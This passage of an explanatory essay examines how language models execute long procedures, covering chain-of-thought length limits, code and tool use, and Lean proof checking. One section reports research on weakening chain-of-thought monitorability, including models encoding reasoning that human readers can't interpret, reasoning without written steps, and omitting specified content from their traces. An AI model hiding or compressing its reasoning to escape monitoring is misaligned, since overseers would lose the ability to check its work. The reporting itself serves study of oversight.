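The difference shows when the shortcut stops working. If s fell to 10% on harder problems while f stayed at 60%, accuracy would fall from 92% to 64%. Longer numbers could have this effect on addition by Haiku's method. The estimate has to narrow the sum to ten consecutive numbers so that the last digit can identify the right one. A rough estimate is enough for two-digit numbers, but for twenty-digit numbers it would have to be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁹, unless the model had another way to find the middle digits. The schoolbook method only needs more repetitions of the same easy step as numbers get longer.

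A model that scores well on short problems may therefore still do poorly on long ones, even if it correctly describes a method that works at any length. A puzzle that the shortcut can't solve, such as the Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks described earlier, is a better test.

### Calculations that have to pass through the text

If a calculation needs a longer chain of dependent operations than a model can do in one pass, some of the intermediate results must pass through tokens that the model has written. The network's fixed number of layers limits the chain's length in each pass. Internal results from earlier tokens don't lengthen it, because the network can use them only in a higher layer than the one that produced them. A written token lengthens the chain because it goes back in at the bottom layer.

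How many must do so depends on how much the model can do between one token and the next. If it can perform at most k dependent steps per pass, a calculation of n steps takes at least n / k passes, rounded up. All but the last of these must leave a result in the text. For a calculation of 100 steps:

| Dependent steps per pass | Results that must pass through the text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 9 |
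| 20 | 4 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

A model that can do ten steps at once might still write out all 100, and up to 90 of those lines could be unnecessary for reaching the answer. The argument shows only that some of the text is necessary.

It also applies only if the calculation has no shortcut, and even a long calculation can have one. The Tower of Hanoi and long sums have the shortcuts described earlier. Tracking an object through a list of rotations is a better example because it probably has none.

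The argument also doesn't guarantee that a person can read the necessary text correctly. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in their text in a form that human readers can't interpret, so the tokens a result has to pass through may not mean what they appear to mean.

Experiments give the argument some support. Jia and Mu's arithmetic results fit it, although their problems may have been short enough to solve in a single pass. Šekrst also cites a study by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, who found that the text influenced the answer more in problems that required more computation and in models trained for reasoning. Larger models without that training tended to reach their answers without using their own text.

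### Harder problems without written reasoning

In late 2026, several groups reported that the number of steps a model can do without writing them down is rising quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind the UK AI Security Institute's warning, mentioned earlier, that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Some of the changes came faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

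One of their tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, describes a broader test on 37 sets of tasks. It estimates how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately. The best guess is 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

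The estimate is shaky because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the sets. The 31 sets with short answers gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. To offset the near-perfect scores, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets on which Astra's performance didn't vary gave 9 minutes instead. For an 80% success rate, the estimate with the imaginary sets was only 1.5 minutes, so Astra is far less reliable without written reasoning than readers might conclude from the main estimate.

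Results on individual tasks are more informative about procedures. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of linked look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Tower of London (moving balls between pegs) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

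In the look-up task, where each result determines where to look next, Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake. So if it writes out a ten-step procedure of this kind, that is no longer evidence that it needed to write the steps. The low scores on Sudoku and KenKen show that this ability doesn't extend to every kind of puzzle. The 40 minutes a person takes can't be converted into a number of dependent steps, because a model may recall a method that a student has to discover, or work on several parts of the problem at once.

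Extra text can also help Astra without containing any reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, though they can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no such benefit from a row of dots. If a model like Astra becomes less accurate when its reasoning is removed, that alone doesn't prove that the content of the reasoning mattered. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of meaningless tokens would be a fairer comparison.

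OpenAI found that models that predict text better also solve more problems without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and calls on all leading developers to publish their own measurements. If the link holds, models will do more reasoning that never appears in the text as they get better at predicting text, even if no developer aims for this.

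Changes in architecture can add to this. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers several times before producing a token. This design allows more dependent steps per token (k in the table above). The same argument applies, but the point at which the text becomes necessary changes.

Models are also gaining control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. Its researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though they describe control and unwritten reasoning as imperfect indicators of this. 凤凰网 reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content on request, but still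 had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

These findings limit what a trace can reveal about the source of an answer, but a reader who can see the lines can still check whether they follow the procedure. According to The Stack, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote after the institute's tests that Astra's raw reasoning was "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". Users normally see only a summary of the reasoning, and in some of the longest tests up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

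## Running the procedure as code or checking it from outside

A model that makes mistakes carrying out a long procedure in text can often still write a correct program for it, as several models did for the Tower of Hanoi. A computer can then run the program. In the swap puzzles, too, giving the model a solver helped far more than letting it write more steps.

### One program in place of many steps

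A program for the Tower of Hanoi has the same few lines for three disks as for twenty. The model has to get those lines right once, and a processor, which almost never makes an error, then does the million moves. Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability c and gets each step of a written run right with probability p. The program is more likely to succeed when c is greater than pⁿ, which is the case for procedures of more than

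n = ln(c) / ln(p)

steps. A model that writes correct programs 90% of the time therefore does better with code beyond about 10 steps if its accuracy per step is 99%, beyond 105 steps if it is 99.9%, and beyond 1,054 if it is 99.99%.

The drawback is that a fault in the program recurs on every run. But a user can test the program on three disks before relying on it for twenty, and can reuse it once it works.

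When a model solves a problem by writing code, the processor carries out the steps. The model only has to sample a correct program, which is usually much shorter than the steps written out, so its success is little evidence that it could reliably carry out the steps itself.

### Reasoning written in Python

In 2021, Nye and colleagues noted that models were bad at predicting the output of programs, even programs for tasks they could write code to solve. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, avoided this weakness by having the model write its reasoning as Python statements and leaving the calculations to the Python interpreter. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The program multiplies the number of bagels by the price and subtracts the result from the initial amount, so the model never has to calculate the cost of the bagels or the money left.

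Gao and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. They also made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits:

| Method | Original problems | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones, so the drop from 72.0% to 61.2% must come from the programs Codex wrote or from the altered questions.

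When Codex had to write the program and then state the result itself, it solved only 23.2% of the original problems. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the interpreter, not from the code format. But such a program names its variables without giving their calculated values, so Codex had to do the whole calculation at once, which is harder than writing down each value along the way.

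*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. Six models attempted 1,113 problems in arithmetic, route-finding, scheduling and similar subjects, first by reasoning in words. They then wrote a program for each problem and worked through it in words, and the researchers ran the same program in Python. Accuracy was 17.2% when the models reasoned in words, 17.4% when they worked through their own programs, and 48.8% when Python ran the programs. In 33.1% of cases, Python gave the right answer and the model's simulation did not, while the reverse happened in 1.6%.

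The size of the advantage depends on the tasks and models. All three methods scored zero on a group of tasks that included sorting. Python has a built-in sorting function, so the required answer format probably caused the failures, rather than the calculation. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4, the scores were closer, at 42.6%, 41.4% and 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but its scores for the two methods with programs cover only 158 and 138 of the 350 problems. If missing results counted as failures, reasoning in words would come first with 50%, and running the program would score 31%.

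### Faults in the code and faults in the simulation

About 70% of the failed programs in Tong and colleagues' main experiment ran normally and returned a wrong answer. The others crashed, took too long or contained invalid code. The user gets no warning that an answer is wrong, and running the program again will produce the same answer.

*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) examines whether a model's own simulation can compensate for such faults. The model receives a programming problem and an input, and must predict the output that a correct program would give. It does this in two ways, both of which begin with writing pseudocode, a description of an algorithm without the exact syntax of a programming language. In the first, the model translates the pseudocode into a real program, and a computer runs it. In the second, the model works through the pseudocode in words. This avoids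 small translation errors, such as a loop that starts one position too late, but the model can still make a mistake when it simulates the steps.

DuET collects ten predictions from each method and takes a vote. If all the valid predictions from one method agree, they count for more. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, according to whether its program passed all the tests for the problem:

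| Method | Program passed | Program failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | 100% | 39.4% |
| Simulating pseudocode | 86.7% | 53.9% |
| DuET | 97.3% | 51.1% |

The 100% is true by definition, since a program that passes every test gives the right outputs. The other figures show that the two methods tend to fail on different problems. Simulation often did better when the program executed up to about 100 lines, and running the program did better when it executed more.

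On the full set of 442 problems, DuET was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a vote among program outputs and 74.1% for a vote among simulations. DuET used twice as many predictions as either vote, but the extra predictions alone probably don't explain the gain, because accuracy was only 73.6% when Han and colleagues combined simulated code with simulated pseudocode.

They also used the predicted outputs to choose the best of 20 programs written by Llama 3.1 8B. The chosen program was correct 48.6% of the time when the choice was based on outputs from running other generated programs, 54.2% when it was based on outputs the model had predicted, and 57.4% with DuET. Han and colleagues suggest that generated programs are a poor check on one another because they tend to be wrong on the same problems.

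### Computing MD5 with 196 tool calls

A model can also choose every step itself and leave only the calculations to tools. It writes a request, known as a tool call, and an ordinary program computes the result and adds it to the text. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, September 2026), a study from the company Leanmcp.com, tested this with MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit "digest" written as 32 hexadecimal digits.

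For a text of up to 55 bytes, MD5 takes 64 rounds. The state consists of four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d. Each round requires three tool calls:

1. Get the constants K and s for the round.
2. Combine b, c and d into a number f, and find out which part of the text, M, to use.
3. Calculate a new value for b.

The third call uses the formula

new b = b + ((a + f + K + M) rotated left by s places)

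where the additions keep only the last 32 bits. The model then has to rearrange the state itself, so that (a, b, c, d) becomes (d, new b, b, c), and copy these numbers into the next calls. With two calls at the start and two at the end, this makes 2 + 3 × 64 + 2 = 196.

With MD5, a model is unlikely to produce the correct answer without running the procedure. A small change in the state changes the digest unpredictably, and Pai and Xian avoided well-known inputs whose digests a model might have memorised. A correct digest is therefore strong evidence that the model carried the state correctly from step to step.

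The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at temperature zero. On servers run by the company Fireworks, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. Another 71 logged runs produced no digest. Some of these looped or stopped early, and others were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Counting all 105 runs gives a success rate of 20%. The rate for genuine attempts lies between the two figures, but the study doesn't report how many runs were aborted. At a constant error rate, 20% and 62% would correspond to accuracies of about 99.2% and 99.8% per call.

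On a second provider's servers, 71 runs produced no digest and two produced wrong ones. The same model can therefore perform very differently depending on the software that runs it.

### Keeping the reasoning in the text

According to Pai and Xian, success depended most on whether the software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Without that reasoning, success "collapses" on the same input, though they give no success rates for the comparison. Putting the same words into the model's visible messages didn't help, and these runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

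They conclude that the separate reasoning channel serves as the model's working memory. Alternatively, the altered format may have confused the model because OpenAI had trained it to expect its reasoning in that channel. In the running-total task, by contrast, reasoning models did well even though the software deleted their earlier reasoning. Each reply in that task contained the complete state, whereas a model computing MD5 without its reasoning has to reconstruct the order of four numbers from its earlier calls.

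In the most demanding version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with other copies of gpt-oss-120b. Each of these "workers" received a single calculation in a fresh context. For each calculation, the software took three samples at temperature 0.7, drew more if there was no majority, and returned the majority answer. The main model and its workers could compute a correct digest without any exact arithmetic from outside, but Pai and Xian don't report a separate success rate for this version.

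The workers' typical mistake was to subtract the wrong multiple of 2³² when a sum was too large. Voting removed most of these errors, as the formula for independent votes predicts. It couldn't fix the main model's errors, because there was no vote on those. Even when the researchers corrected every worker's answer, a run failed if the main model had passed on the wrong state.

The most common new error was in rearranging the four numbers. In seven long runs, all unsuccessful, the model made a stranger error and jumped from round 39 to round 48. MD5 uses a different function for each group of 16 rounds, and this jump skipped the second half of the third group. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31, the second half of the second group. Skipping eight rounds removes 24 calls and leaves 172, the length of one failed run that Pai and Xian mention.

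Random slips would be unlikely to occur in the same place so often. Pai and Xian suggest that the skip may be characteristic of this model. Sampling the whole run again might therefore repeat the skip, but a program that counted the rounds could easily have prevented it.

This experiment does address the question about sampling, because the model chose every call and copied every number itself. It shows that gpt-oss-120b can complete 196 dependent steps, though not reliably. Pai and Xian argue that such models can direct long, exact workflows without a controller written by a programmer. The experiment's success rates don't support that claim for work where one wrong number matters. Python's standard library can already compute MD5 digests.

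### Checking steps the model usually gets wrong

Unlike voting, an outside checker can succeed even when a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, provided that the right answer appears sometimes. Suppose a model proposes a correct step with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct step and a share α of the wrong ones. The model tries again until the checker accepts. The accepted step is then correct with probability

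p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

If the checker never accepts a wrong step (α = 0), every accepted step is correct, even if the model is right only 10% of the time and needs ten attempts per step on average. If the checker accepts one in a thousand of the same model's wrong steps, accepted steps are correct 99.1% of the time, and the chance of getting 196 steps right is only 17%. A long run therefore needs a checker that almost never accepts a wrong step.

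Proof assistants come close to this. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the axioms and earlier theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes the largest Lean proof so far. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a version that Lean could check, in 13 million lines of code.

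The agents made many mistakes. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that stores the theorems and their dependencies outside the models' text. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, also describes false lemmas that reviewing agents had approved. On the last evening, one agent found that it had wrongly cancelled a multiplication when approving a lemma, since two different maps can give the same result after multiplying. Such mistakes wasted time, but they couldn't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean requires a valid proof of every lemma the theorem uses.

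The platform labeled a theorem "Proved" if it followed from the statements it depended on, and the platform checked these links one at a time. That wasn't quite enough to verify the whole proof, so a final recheck recompiled all 29,511 theorems and tested whether any chain of dependencies was circular. Two independent checkers also examined the result.

The proof is reliable even though the agents' sampling was not. It doesn't show whether a model can follow a fixed procedure, because the agents could reach the theorem by any valid route. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, also sees a limit to what the result shows. According to The Next Web, he says it reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

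Outside checking is most useful when a step is hard to find but easy to check, as in a proof. To check that a model is following the Tower of Hanoi procedure exactly, a program has to work out which move the procedure requires at each step. That program could make the moves itself, so the model would be unnecessary. Simpler checks, such as counting the disks or the rounds, catch only some errors.

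### When the statement or the checker is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the meaning was easy to check. People wrote the one-line statement to be proved, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's main mathematical library.

Models often mistranslate less familiar statements. In *Magenta* (2026), a model translated 30 competition problems into Lean many times. About two thirds of the translations were valid Lean code, but a judge rejected 67% of these because they didn't match the original problem. Only 22% of all translations passed both tests.

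The original wording can also be ambiguous, and a proof can't show which reading the user meant. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of programs with Lean proofs, gives the example of a task that requires dates in mm-dd-yyyy format but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

When a model repeatedly fails to prove a statement, the statement may be false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three false statements survived several rounds of AI review. The agents kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

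The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean accepted. It exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's definition gave an empty result, but the compiled program returned the whole text. These two results contradict each other, and any theorem follows from a contradiction. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within days. A list of the proof's assumptions also showed that it relied on the compiler, whereas Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

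### Judgement and calls to tools

Many procedures contain steps that no one can write as exact code. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks is to count the vegetables in a list that also includes chairs and fridges. The model decides which items are vegetables, and Python adds them up. If the model leaves out the cabbage, the total will be wrong even though Python adds correctly. In the poker experiment described earlier, code could have prevented the errors in which a model misapplied a correct rule, but not those that came from poor estimates of its chances.

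The 2025 survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* describes Chain of Code, a method in which an interpreter runs the parts of a program that it can and a language model works out the results of the others. This confines sampling errors to fewer steps, but a procedure with a thousand decisions about contracts or medical records still depends on a sampled answer for each one.

A model that uses tools can also make new mistakes, by choosing the wrong tool, giving it the wrong input or ignoring the result. The exact MD5 tools correctly processed whatever numbers gpt-oss-120b gave them, whether or not those numbers were right. A log shows which calls the model made, but to recognise a wrong input, the user or another program needs the correct one for comparison.
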